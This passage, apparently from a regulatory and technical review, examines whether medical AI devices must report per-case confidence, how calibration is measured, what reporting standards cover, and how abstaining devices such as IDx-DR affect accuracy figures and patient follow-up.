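The Digital Omnibus made the same move for machinery but, as a safeguard, requires the Commission to write the relevant AI Act requirements into the machinery rules. These must apply by 2 August 2028. If the device reform included a similar obligation, the move might change little for users. Without one, a manufacturer could satisfy the law by stating limits of accuracy, as it does now.

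The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organizations, opposes removing medical devices from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Some of its members certify medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Device manufacturers do too, since a single set of rules would cost them less.

Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Spanish outlet Redacción Médica reported on 25 November, in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), that Parliament would vote in December, earlier than the Council of the European Union's target of early 2027. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a final text. As of 5 December 2026, Articles 13 and 15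 are due to apply to most new AI devices from August 2028, but that could change.

### Canada, the UK and the international principles

Canada's binding rules resemble the older parts of the EU's. Its Medical Devices Regulations require a device that measures something to stay within tolerance limits appropriate to its medical purpose. They also require manufacturers to validate software performance. Neither rule mentions a confidence output.

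Health Canada's February 2025 guidance on machine learning devices covers the evidence a manufacturer should supply, from design through monitoring after sale. It treats false positives, false negatives and automation bias as risks to manage. A manufacturer could use a confidence output to help manage them, but may choose other measures.

In 2021, regulators in the US, Canada and the UK jointly published ten principles of good machine learning practice. One, on model design, recommends that developers consider "uncertainty/variability in the device inputs, outputs" and conditions of use. Another recommends giving users clear information on performance in appropriate subgroups, acceptable inputs and known limitations. A further principle concerns how clinicians and AI perform together.

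The principle on model design explicitly covers the uncertainty of outputs, but only as something developers should consider. A developer could study how much its model's outputs vary, decide the variation is acceptable, and never tell clinicians about it.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published ten principles in January 2025 that build on the 2021 document. This gives the principles a wider audience, but each country still decides whether to put them into its own rules.

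In June 2024, the same three regulators published principles on transparency. They define transparency as the degree to which a manufacturer clearly communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how the model reached a result. Lechuga López and colleagues see the principles as consistent with the aims of uncertainty quantification, which uses statistical methods to estimate how uncertain a model is.

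An explanation of a result is different from a measure of confidence in it. A retinal device could highlight the spot that led it to report disease without indicating whether such spots are disease 95% of the time or 55%. A clinician might even trust the result more because the highlighted spot looks like a reason for it.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has also worked on this subject on its own, through Project Glass Box, part of its program for reforming the regulation of medical software. The project looks at how people's ability to interpret an AI device affects safety. It too is mainly about understanding the model, but a clinician may understand a model well without knowing how reliable it is for an unusual patient.

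### Do regulations mention uncertainty quantification?

In their 2025 survey, Lechuga López and colleagues wrote that current regulations for AI in health care "rarely explicitly mention" uncertainty quantification, citing 2024 work by Schmidt and colleagues. The claim holds for the binding texts discussed here. The EU device rules refer to accuracy, precision and repeatability, and Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act refer to accuracy and robustness, but none of these provisions uses the term "uncertainty quantification".

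The claim holds less well for guidance, because the FDA's January 2025 draft discusses the uncertainty of device outputs at some length and the 2021 principles mention it briefly. "Rarely" is about right for law and guidance together, but it could mislead readers into thinking regulators have ignored the subject.

Looking for particular words is also a poor test, because device manufacturers often use "confidence" to mean something else. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give a common formula for checking automated inspection on production lines, where software looks for defective parts. The number of defective parts that the software must catch in a row, without missing any, is

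n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where R is the detection rate the manufacturer wants to demonstrate and C is the confidence level. For typical high-risk values of R = 99% and C = 95%, n comes to 298.07, so the software has to catch 299 in a row. Software that detects exactly 99% of defects would pass that test only about 5% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is higher. But the 95%, like the 95% of a confidence interval, does not describe any single part.

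In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the researchers González, Fuchs and colleagues also recommend that manufacturers provide methods for estimating confidence in each of an AI model's predictions. They note that deep learning models tend to be overconfident and that a manufacturer often cannot read the uncertainty directly from a model's output.

One method they describe is to train several models and compare their answers. If five models give a patient scores of 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.72, they agree closely. If the scores are 0.35, 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.70, the average is still 0.70, but the disagreement suggests that the patient may be unlike those in the training data. A device that displayed only the average would hide this disagreement. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so close agreement does not prove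 that they are right.

Telling users about a risk may not control it, as the FDA cautions in its draft, and clinicians may come to ignore a device that warns about half of all patients. González and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a model's failures do not signify a risk if the system communicates its uncertainty about predictions that may be wrong.

Lechuga López and colleagues suggest that regulators match the requirement to the risk, with stronger demands for radiology and surgery than for fitness trackers. They also want regulatory frameworks to include benchmarks for calibration, for recognizing unfamiliar cases and for passing uncertain ones to a human. Matching the requirement to the risk seems more practical than a single rule for every device. The EU already sorts devices by the harm an error could cause, so it could attach such a requirement to its higher classes.

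The table compares the main texts.

| Instrument | Binding? | Confidence for a single case | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Devices Regulation, Annex I | Yes | No duty to show it | Sufficient accuracy and precision, with stated limits, for diagnostic and measuring devices |
| EU in vitro diagnostics regulation, Annex I | Yes | No duty to show it | Evidence on measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, where applicable |
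| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | From 2 August 2028 for most new AI devices | No duty to show it; instructions must help users interpret outputs, where applicable | Declared accuracy and metrics, and circumstances that may affect them |
| Canada's Medical Devices Regulations | Yes | No duty to show it | Appropriate tolerance limits for measuring devices; validated software performance |
| Health Canada's 2025 guidance | No | No duty to show it | Evidence of performance from testing and clinical validation |
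| Good machine learning practice principles (2021; IMDRF version 2025) | No | The 2021 text recommends that developers consider uncertainty in outputs | The 2021 text recommends information on performance in appropriate subgroups |
| Transparency principles of the US, Canadian and UK regulators (2024) | No | No duty to show it; the model's logic, when available | Clear communication of performance |

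## Must the stated probabilities be right?

No general device rule in the United States or the European Union sets a level of calibration that a medical AI model must reach. The FDA's draft guidance lists calibration tests among the methods a manufacturer might use, and the main standards for research on clinical prediction cover them too. But whoever runs the test decides how much error is acceptable.

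Even if testing shows that a model's probabilities for each diagnosis are accurate, a clinician who sees only the top diagnosis can badly underestimate the patient's risk of dying.

### How researchers measure calibration

Suppose the imaginary retinal device gives each of 400 clinic patients one of four probabilities, and specialists then determine who has the disease.

| Stated probability | Patients | Ill patients expected | Ill patients found | Observed share |
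|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 70 | 70% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80% |

The stated probabilities add up to 200 ill patients, which matches the actual total. But the stated probability for each group is off by 10 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% Wilson interval for 20 ill patients in 100 is 13.3% to 28.9%, which excludes the stated 10%.

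A calibration plot shows these gaps. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) recommends putting the estimated values on the horizontal axis and the observed values on the vertical axis, with a smooth curve fitted to the individual data. A perfectly calibrated model produces a diagonal line. The retinal device's points would fall above the diagonal at 10% and 60%, and below it at 40% and 90%.

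Researchers often summarize the plot with an intercept a and a slope b. They convert each probability to log-odds and fit a line, where p is the stated probability and o is the observed share:

ln(o / (1 − o)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Perfect calibration gives an intercept (a) of 0 and a slope (b) of 1. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept means the model underestimates risk overall. A slope below 1 means its probabilities are too extreme. The retinal device has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.70, so a developer might pull all its probabilities toward 50%. That would improve the 90% predictions by lowering them to about 82%. But it would also lower the 60% predictions to 57%, even though 70% of the patients who receive them are ill. The developer could have seen this problem in the plot, but not in the intercept and slope.

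Expected calibration error reduces the plot to one number. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* defines it as the weighted average, across bins of patients, of the absolute difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. With the four groups as bins, every difference is 10 points, so the error is 10 points. Suppose instead that there are two bins, one for patients with stated probabilities below 50% and one for those above. In the lower bin, the average stated probability is 25%, and 25% of patients are ill. In the upper bin, both figures are 75%. The error is now zero, although no prediction has changed.

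Very small bins cause the opposite problem. If each bin holds one patient, the observed frequency is always 0% or 100%, so a prediction of 70% appears to be off by 30 or 70 points even when the model is perfectly calibrated. A buyer who receives this figure from a vendor should ask how many bins the vendor used, where their edges lie and how many patients are in each.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). The retinal device scores 0.195. If it had stated the observed shares (20%, 30%, 70% and 80%), it would have scored 0.185, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.195. The rest reflects how poorly the device separates ill patients from healthy ones.

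*Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* also treats a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration, which is not always true. Suppose a second device gives all 200 ill patients an 80% probability of illness and all 200 healthy patients a 20% probability. Its Brier score is 0.04, far better than the first device's 0.195, but its probabilities are off by 20 points instead of 10. A good Brier score can come from excellent discrimination, so it cannot replace a calibration plot.

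### What the FDA draft recommends

The FDA uses "calibration" in two senses in its January 2025 draft. In the part on model development, it asks manufacturers to explain "any calibration of the model output". This probably means an adjustment after training, like the slope correction above. The word "any" leaves manufacturers free to make no adjustment.

The draft says that prognostic decision support devices, which estimate what will happen to a patient, "may need" calibration analysis, discrimination analysis or both, among other methods. For a device that gives a continuous score for disease risk, it lists a calibration plot, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and decision curve analysis. A manufacturer could follow the draft's wording by using only an ROC curve, which measures discrimination and not whether the stated probabilities are right, although a reviewer might well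 ask for more.

The recommendations also depend on what the device shows. For a yes-or-no output, the draft lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios. If a manufacturer converts a probability to "positive" before displaying the result, these measures don't test the probability.

Decision curve analysis is useful because it connects probabilities to what clinicians do with them. It computes a model's net benefit at each threshold t, the risk at which a clinician would act:

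net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

Suppose clinicians refer anyone with at least a 15% risk, which means they accept between five and six unnecessary referrals to find one ill patient. Using the retinal device's probabilities, they refer the 300 patients given 40% or more, of whom 180 are ill, for a net benefit of about 0.397. Ignoring the device and referring all 400 patients would give a net benefit of about 0.412. The device makes their decisions worse because it gives 10% to a group whose actual risk is 20%. At a threshold of 50%, however, using the device is much better than referring everyone (a net benefit of 0.25 against 0).

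The draft sets no limits for intercept, slope or calibration error, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers set success criteria before the study and justify them clinically. A single limit would not suit all devices, because the effect of an error depends on how close the patient's risk is to the threshold at which doctors act. If doctors treat everyone above 20%, an error of 3 points does not change the treatment of a patient with a 60% risk. But if they investigate everyone above 2%, and the device gives 1% for a patient whose true risk is 4%, they will miss a patient they should have investigated. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* also treats acceptable levels of calibration error as dependent on context. But a manufacturer that sets its own limit has an interest in choosing a generous one, so the clinical justification matters as much as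 the result.

### What the research standards cover

Seven standards come up often in discussions of medical AI. Some help readers judge a study or product, while others concern only whether researchers have described their work fully.

| Standard | Subject | What users of the standard examine |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that develop or test prediction models | The write-up |
| PROBAST+AI | Prediction models and studies of them | The methods, and whether the model suits the intended use |
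| STARD-AI | Studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI tests | The write-up |
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical evaluation of AI decision support | The write-up |
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials of AI | The write-up |
| FUTURE-AI | Guidelines for trustworthy AI in health care | The design and evaluation of the tool |
| BS 30440 | A British standard for validating health care AI | The product and the evidence for it |

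TRIPOD+AI has the most detailed reporting items on calibration. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should specify every measure and plot they used to evaluate the model, such as those for calibration (item 12e). They should describe any recalibration after the evaluation (item 12f) and report its results (item 24). They should also give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (item 23a), and state whether the model outputs probabilities or classes and how the developers chose any thresholds (item 15).

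Researchers who never tested calibration could satisfy item 12e by accurately listing the measures they did use. This is consistent with the checklist's purpose, since Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a tool for appraising quality. A vendor's claim that a study "follows TRIPOD+AI" therefore does not show that the model is well calibrated.

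Rebalancing training data is a common cause of bad probabilities. When a disease is rare, developers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients so that it has enough examples of the disease to learn from. The model then learns probabilities for a population in which half the people are ill. If 10% are ill in practice, a stated 50% should be 10%, and a stated 80% should be about 31%. The error does not change how the model ranks patients, so a test of discrimination would not reveal it. Item 13 of TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report any rebalancing and any recalibration that followed.

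*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging the study itself. Question 4.4 in the part on model development asks whether developers who rebalanced the data also recalibrated the model or its predictions. The part on evaluation asks whether they tested the model on data without that rebalancing. Question 4.7 asks whether they evaluated performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples.

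PROBAST+AI does not set a pass mark for calibration either. Assessors rate the risk of bias in an evaluation as low, high or unclear, and a "no" to one question does not automatically produce a high rating. A low rating means the reported performance is probably close to the true performance, which may itself be poor. For example, a well-run study might find that only 40% of the patients to whom a model gives a 70% chance of illness are actually ill. The study would deserve a low rating for risk of bias, but hospitals should not use the model without recalibrating it.

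People easily confuse reporting guidelines with tools for assessing methods. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review, classes PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline, although Moons and colleagues designed it to assess methods. They also suggest that health professionals use it before buying a model, which makes it more useful for procurement than a reporting guideline.

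The standards for clinical studies mostly don't address whether stated probabilities are right. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes DECIDE-AI as covering safety and human factors in early live use, and CONSORT-AI as covering how people interact with the AI, the skills they need and the analysis of errors. That analysis could reveal confident mistakes, but a list of mistakes does not show how often a stated 70% is right. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* scores papers on how many DECIDE-AI items they report, so a paper can score highly even if its model is unreliable. STARD-AI is also a reporting guideline, so researchers who follow it must disclose their results but don't have to reach a particular level.

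FUTURE-AI and BS 30440 deal with the tool more directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking the calibration slope and the probability ranges that matter clinically, citing FUTURE-AI, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI. The British Standards Institution wrote BS 30440 as a specification that an auditor can check a product against. A buyer offered a certificate should still ask which calibration measures the auditor saw and what limits the manufacturer set.

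Reviews suggest that published studies often lack this evidence. Moons and colleagues report that reviews consistently found most studies of AI prediction models poorly conducted and reported, partly because researchers assessed predictive performance inadequately. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the original PROBAST because many of the studies lacked details such as calibration, so a full PROBAST+AI assessment would mostly have recorded missing information. These reviews do not, however, establish what share of clinical models has been tested for calibration.

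### When an accurate diagnosis gives the wrong risk

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead if the next person or program sees only its most likely answer. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who has chest discomfort. A model gives probabilities for five causes, and a separate table gives the share of patients with each cause who die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. The last column below is the product of the two.

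| Cause | Probability for this patient | Risk of death or cardiac arrest with this cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease, such as reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.052% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.018% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
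| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |

The contributions add up to 5.57%. Among 1,000 patients with this output, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, 20 of them because of aortic dissection, the least likely cause. But if the software passes on only "gastroesophageal disease", the next user may look up the risk for that condition and get 0.1%, which is more than fifty times too low. This can happen even when the model has correctly chosen the most likely diagnosis.

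Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors, the first of which is losing information. Suppose two patients each have a 70% chance of a condition with a 1% risk of a bad outcome. The remaining 30% is the chance of a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and a 90% risk for the other. Their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%, yet both get the same label with the same confidence, so showing "70%" beside the label would not reveal the difference.

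The second error is attaching the wrong risk to the label. The 0.1% risk applies to patients who actually have gastroesophageal disease, but the patients a model labels as having it include some with a missed dissection. A developer can fix this without showing more probabilities by following the labeled patients and measuring how many die or have a cardiac arrest.

Suppose half of the patients labeled with gastroesophageal disease have a 1% risk and half have a 5% risk. The developer could replace the stated 0.1% with the group's true average of 3%. That would remove the second error but not the first, because the label would still not distinguish the patients at 1% from those at 5%. In this example the second error is larger, adding 0.00084 to the average squared error of the predictions, while the first adds 0.0004.

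The label does not always lead to a different decision. Humpherys and Jones give a condition under which it cannot. Let q be the probability of the leading diagnosis, and let D be the largest difference between the risk for that diagnosis and the risk for any other. Using the label alone can change the calculated risk by at most

B = (1 − q) × D

If the label's risk differs from the threshold for action by more than B, the label and the full list of probabilities lead to the same decision. For the chest-pain patient, B is 0.48 × 49.9%, or about 24 percentage points. If doctors order a scan at a risk of 2%, the label's 0.1% is only 1.9 points from the threshold, so the label and the full list could lead to different decisions. In this case they do, because the full list's risk of 5.57% justifies a scan and the label's 0.1% does not.

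The same test can give the opposite result. In the second example, a radiologist's category of "probably benign" carries a 1% risk of cancer, and the next category carries 6%. The threshold is 2%, which is 1 point above the benign category's risk. If a model gives the benign category a 90% probability, B is 0.5 points, less than that 1-point distance, so the decisions agree. If the model gives it 70%, B is 1.5 points and the actual risk is 2.5%, which is above the threshold, so the decisions disagree.

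Meeting the condition guarantees that the decisions agree, but they can also agree when it is not met. If doctors ordered the scan only when the risk was at least 10%, both 0.1% and 5.57% would fall below the threshold, even though B is still 24 points. Agreement does not make the decision right, since both figures could be wrong.

Adding up the risks gives the right answer only if two assumptions hold. The probabilities of the diagnoses must be right for this patient, and the risk within each diagnosis must not depend on anything else known about the patient. Humpherys and Jones call the second assumption rigidity, and a calibration test of the diagnoses does not check it. Suppose the patient has low blood pressure, and acute coronary syndrome is fatal or stops the heart in 40% of patients who have both, instead of 15%. The total risk rises from 5.57% to about 10.1%, although the probability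 of every diagnosis is still correct. If rigidity fails badly enough, the calculated total can be further from the true risk than the label's risk is.

Calibration is also weaker than the first assumption, because it describes groups, not individuals. Many calibration tests also check only the leading answer. Suppose that 52% of patients with this output have gastroesophageal disease, but the model has swapped the probabilities of muscle pain and aortic dissection. A test of the leading answer would not detect the swap, even though the true risk would be about 12.6%.

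Humpherys and Jones propose that developers pass on the full list of probabilities, the calculated outcome risk, or a partial list that states how much probability is missing. A partial list can be enough for a decision. If an insurer receives only the two benign diagnoses and rescales them to 100%, it calculates a risk of 0.1%. If it also learns that 30% of the probability belongs to conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the total risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, which is enough to approve a scan under a 2% rule.

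These are proposals, not FDA requirements, and all the clinical numbers are invented. The paper proves that the errors can occur, but it doesn't establish how often they occur in hospitals or whether clinicians decide better when they see more probabilities. The argument still exposes a gap in device review. A manufacturer that offers its product only for diagnosis may have tested every diagnosis carefully without testing the outcome risk that a hospital or insurer later derives from the product's output.

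### When nobody is certain who was ill

A calibration test compares a model's probabilities with the reference standard, so errors in the standard can look like errors in the model. Suppose the specialists who examined the 400 retinal patients misjudge one in eight of the ill patients and one in eight of the healthy ones. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 10% of the patients it gives a 10% probability of disease are ill, but the specialists would diagnose 20%, because they would miss some of the few ill patients and wrongly diagnose many more of the healthy ones. Of the patients given a 90% probability, they would diagnose only 80%.

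Those are the same gaps as in the first and last rows of the table of retinal patients. The specialists' mistakes could explain both, and if they do, a developer who adjusted the model to close the gaps would make it worse. The mistakes could not explain the second row, because they would make a true 40% appear as 42.5%, and the specialists found 30%. But a developer can tell these cases apart only by knowing how often the specialists are wrong, which usually requires a better reference standard.

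The number of specialists who label each photograph also affects how well calibrated a model looks. Suppose each specialist, judging independently, has a 70% chance of seeing disease in each of a set of ambiguous photographs. If one specialist labels each photograph, about 70% get the label "disease", and a model that gives each a 70% probability looks perfectly calibrated. If three specialists vote, the majority finds disease in about 78% of the photographs, and with five, about 84%. The same model now seems to underestimate risk on the same photographs. A calibration result therefore means little unless the manufacturer explains how the panel reached its verdicts.

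The standards cover part of this problem. TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to define the outcome, describe the people who assessed it if the assessment was subjective, and report any steps to blind them. PROBAST+AI asks whether researchers defined and assessed outcomes appropriately, and in a similar way for everyone. The FDA draft recommends that study protocols describe how testers hide the device's output from the people who set the reference standard. Blinding matters for calibration because a specialist who has seen "90%" may be more inclined to find disease, which would make the 90% look more accurate than it is. None of these items covers how often the assessors disagreed.

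Researchers can preserve disagreement among specialists by recording every specialist's judgment instead of a single verdict. Lechuga López and colleagues describe work on breast cancer tissue that used a distribution of probabilities for each label to improve annotation quality. With such data, a developer can test whether a model gives intermediate probabilities to the cases that divide specialists, although the test does not show which specialists were right.

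## May a device decline a case and pass it to a clinician?

Yes, the FDA has authorized devices that give no result for some patients, and no general device rule in the United States or the European Union limits how many cases a device may decline. The FDA's recommendations and labeling cover how manufacturers account for declined cases in testing and what clinicians should do with those patients.

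Declining a case can make a device safer, because it avoids a guess based on, for example, a blurry photograph. But declining can also make the device look more accurate than it is, and it helps the patient only if someone else takes over the case.

### Setting the threshold

A device that can abstain needs a score, such as its confidence in an answer, and a threshold for that score. Suppose the imaginary retinal device estimates each patient's probability of disease. If the estimate is 10%, the more likely answer is "healthy", with 90% confidence. The device gives the more likely answer if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise it abstains and, if the clinic has a procedure for deferral, the patient goes to an eye specialist.

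The table covers 1,000 patients assessed by a well-calibrated device. The last two columns of each row show what happens if the clinic sets the threshold at that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Patients | Wrong answers in this group | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 80% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 150 | 45 | 95% | 8.9% |
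| 60% | 50 | 20 | 100% | 10.5% |

An error rate therefore means little without the coverage. A vendor could truthfully advertise this device as 98% accurate or as 89.5% accurate.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, set out the basic rule for choosing a threshold. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If q is the probability that the device's best answer is right, answering costs 1 − q on average, so the device should abstain when

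1 − q > c

If c is 0.15, the retinal device should answer for the 98% and 90% groups and abstain on the rest. Its 40 errors then add a loss of 40 and its 200 abstentions add 30, for a total of 70. The total loss would be 105 if it answered for everyone and 85 if it answered only for the 98% group.

A buyer can also use the rule to infer from a device's behavior how bad it treats an abstention as being, relative to an error. Answering at 98% confidence but abstaining at 90% makes sense only if an abstention is between 2% and 10% as bad as an error. The buyer can then ask whether that range matches the real cost of a specialist's appointment.

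In medicine, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 1, a false alarm 0.2 and a referral 0.05. To minimize the expected penalty, the device should answer "healthy" below a 5% risk, answer "disease" above 75%, and refer everyone in between to a specialist. It would refer a patient with a 10% risk even though "healthy" would be right nine times out of ten.

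All of this depends on calibration, because a device that understates risk will clear people whom its own rule would refer.

### When the clinician may also be wrong

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost, but a clinician may be very reliable on one kind of case and poor on another. Methods for "learning to defer", which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) described in *Predict Responsibly*, also model how accurate the human is. Let h be the chance that the clinician gets this kind of case wrong, and k the cost of the clinician's time. The device should defer when

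1 − q > h + k

Suppose the device has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two patients, and the penalty for deferring, k, is 0.05. Specialists are wrong about 5% of patients like the first, so the expected loss is 0.10 if the device defers and 0.30 if it answers, and deferring is clearly better. The second patient has a cataract that blurs the photograph, and specialists who see only that photograph are wrong 40% of the time. Deferring this patient has an expected loss of 0.45, so the device should answer.

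Neither choice is good for the second patient, who needs a better photograph or an in-person examination. Deferral works best when the clinician gets new information along with the case.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens, Barsbey and colleagues, 2023) tested CoDoC, a system of this kind. CoDoC learns from an AI model's scores, clinicians' opinions and the true results in past cases. It finds the ranges of scores in which clinicians were more reliable than the model, and defers new cases in those ranges to a clinician.

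On past mammograms from a UK screening program, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual readings by two radiologists, missed cancers at the same rate, and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI models, so the benefit depends on the model. The team tested CoDoC as research software on stored cases, and no regulator had set conditions for the cases it passed on.

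A hospital that uses such a system also needs to know which clinicians' accuracy the system learned. If the training data came from breast specialists but general radiologists now receive the deferred cases, h will be too low, and the system will probably defer too often.

### How refused cases distort accuracy

In an appendix to its January 2025 draft, the FDA warns about quality-control algorithms, which discard "low" quality inputs before the diagnostic model processes them. Some of those inputs may be good images of difficult cases. If the manufacturer leaves them out of the accuracy figures, those figures will be based on easier cases than the ones clinicians will see.

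The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical devices, A and B, that use phone cameras to detect a skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but A discards more images. A may appear more accurate than B because its test contains fewer hard cases. The FDA is also concerned that more patients than warranted may get no result.

Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and the model finds 95% of the 80 easy cases and half of the 20 hard ones.

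| Method | Diseased patients found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The device answers every case | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| The device refuses the 20 hard cases, and the manufacturer leaves them out | 76 of 80 | 95% |
| The device refuses the 20 hard cases, and the manufacturer counts them as missed | 76 of 100 | 76% |

The last row is the worst-case check the FDA recommends. Manufacturers should also report the proportion of cases the device discards and analyze those cases to check that they are not just the difficult ones. Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their quality criteria, explain how these suit the intended patients and settings, and account for every patient enrolled in a study.

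The 76% is deliberately pessimistic, since the device would have found ten of the hard cases if it had answered. But the 95% is too optimistic unless someone else examines the patients the device declined. If specialists see all 20 and find 18, the clinic finds 94 of the 100. If only half of the 20 attend their appointments, the specialists find about nine and the total falls to about 85, slightly below the 86 the device would have found by answering every case.

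In this example, refusing hard cases helps only if the clinic finds more than half of the patients the device refused. A manufacturer can measure how many cases its device refuses, but the result for patients also depends on appointments and transport, which the manufacturer does not control.

### An autonomous device and its ungradable images

IDx-DR, the retinal software the FDA authorized in 2018, gives a result without a clinician interpreting the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The sites' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images, which a specialist reading center graded as the reference standard.

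IDx-DR gave a disease result for 819 of the 852 patients with a completed reference grading, a coverage of 96.1%. Of those 819, 198 had more than mild disease, and the device detected 173 of them, an observed sensitivity of 87.4%. It gave no result for the remaining 33 patients because of image quality, and ten of them had more than mild disease.

If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83.2% (173 of 208), which is below the trial's 85% goal. If all ten went to a specialist who found the disease, the combined sensitivity would be 88.0%. The difference comes entirely from the follow-up, since the device's contribution is the same in both calculations.

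Abràmoff and colleagues reported a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, assuming that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 patients for whom the reading center produced no completed grading. This figure does not include the patients whom the device refused.

The FDA's summary, as copied in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the number of patients the device refused as 33 in one place and 38 in another, though it too reports that ten of them had the disease. With 38 refusals, coverage would be 95.6%. The difference is small, but a buyer should ask for a table that accounts for every patient.

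IDx-DR declines a case only after the operator has had several chances to retake the photographs. The software checks the images within seconds and reports whether any problem is with the field of view or the image quality. In the trial, 64.7% of patients completed the procedure at the first attempt, and 19.7% needed three retries. Staff had to use drops to widen the pupils of 23.6% of patients. A clinic that could not use drops might therefore have had no result for about a quarter of its patients with the same software.

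Patients with other eye problems may also be less likely to get a result. Among patients whose results the researchers could not analyze, 47.9% had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10.4% of the others. The figures do not show how much cataracts increase IDx-DR's refusals, because the first group includes 40 patients without a reference grading and a poor photograph can make the lens hard to assess.

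According to the warnings in Innolitics' copy of the FDA's summary, a patient with no result "should always be immediately retested or referred to an eye care provider". If the device still gives no result after drops, the patient may have sight-threatening disease or another problem such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider.

The binding special controls for this type of device are less specific. Besides the warnings about image quality, eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* (2026) lists a training program on taking good photographs and a warning that patients must be advised to get follow-up care. The controls do not limit how often a device may refuse a case or state who must examine a refused patient. They require the labeling to summarize performance "for each output". The FDA could argue that "insufficient quality" is an output, in which case a manufacturer would have to report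 how often it occurs.

Rejected images can affect precision studies too. In IDx-DR's study, three operators photographed 24 patients ten times each. The device rejected five of the 240 sets of images, all from one patient, and the manufacturer left them out. The results agreed in 234 of the remaining 235 sets, or 99.6%. Counting the five rejected sets as failures to reproduce a result lowers the figure to 97.5%.

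### What happens to patients without a result

Turning an abstention into a deferral can take a lot of work, as eye-screening programs show. An AI screening program in northern India advised patients to visit the district hospital if their photographs were ungradable or showed at least moderate disease. Researchers telephoned the patients a month later to find out whether they had gone, according to *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

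*In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* describes a stricter program that relied on human graders. It recommended that patients with an indeterminate grade get the same follow-up as patients with severe disease, and a call center tried up to three times to schedule each appointment. If one eye was indeterminate and the other showed any retinopathy, the program treated the patient as positive.

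A screening program can also retry a case in stages before referring the patient to a specialist. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* reviewed 1,052 consecutive patients whom one institution screened with IDx-DR. When the first photographs were ungradable, staff widened the pupils with eye drops and ran the software again. The program also had people read images a second time. Retrying in stages can reduce the number of specialist appointments, but it requires staff who can give the drops.

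Without a fixed procedure, patients can get very different care. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* notes that professional guidelines suggest referring anyone whose photographs staff cannot obtain or assess, but some primary care doctors repeated the screening instead. Some patients learned only from an online portal that their photographs were ungradable and may not have realized that they still needed an eye examination.

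### Devices that settle only one kind of case

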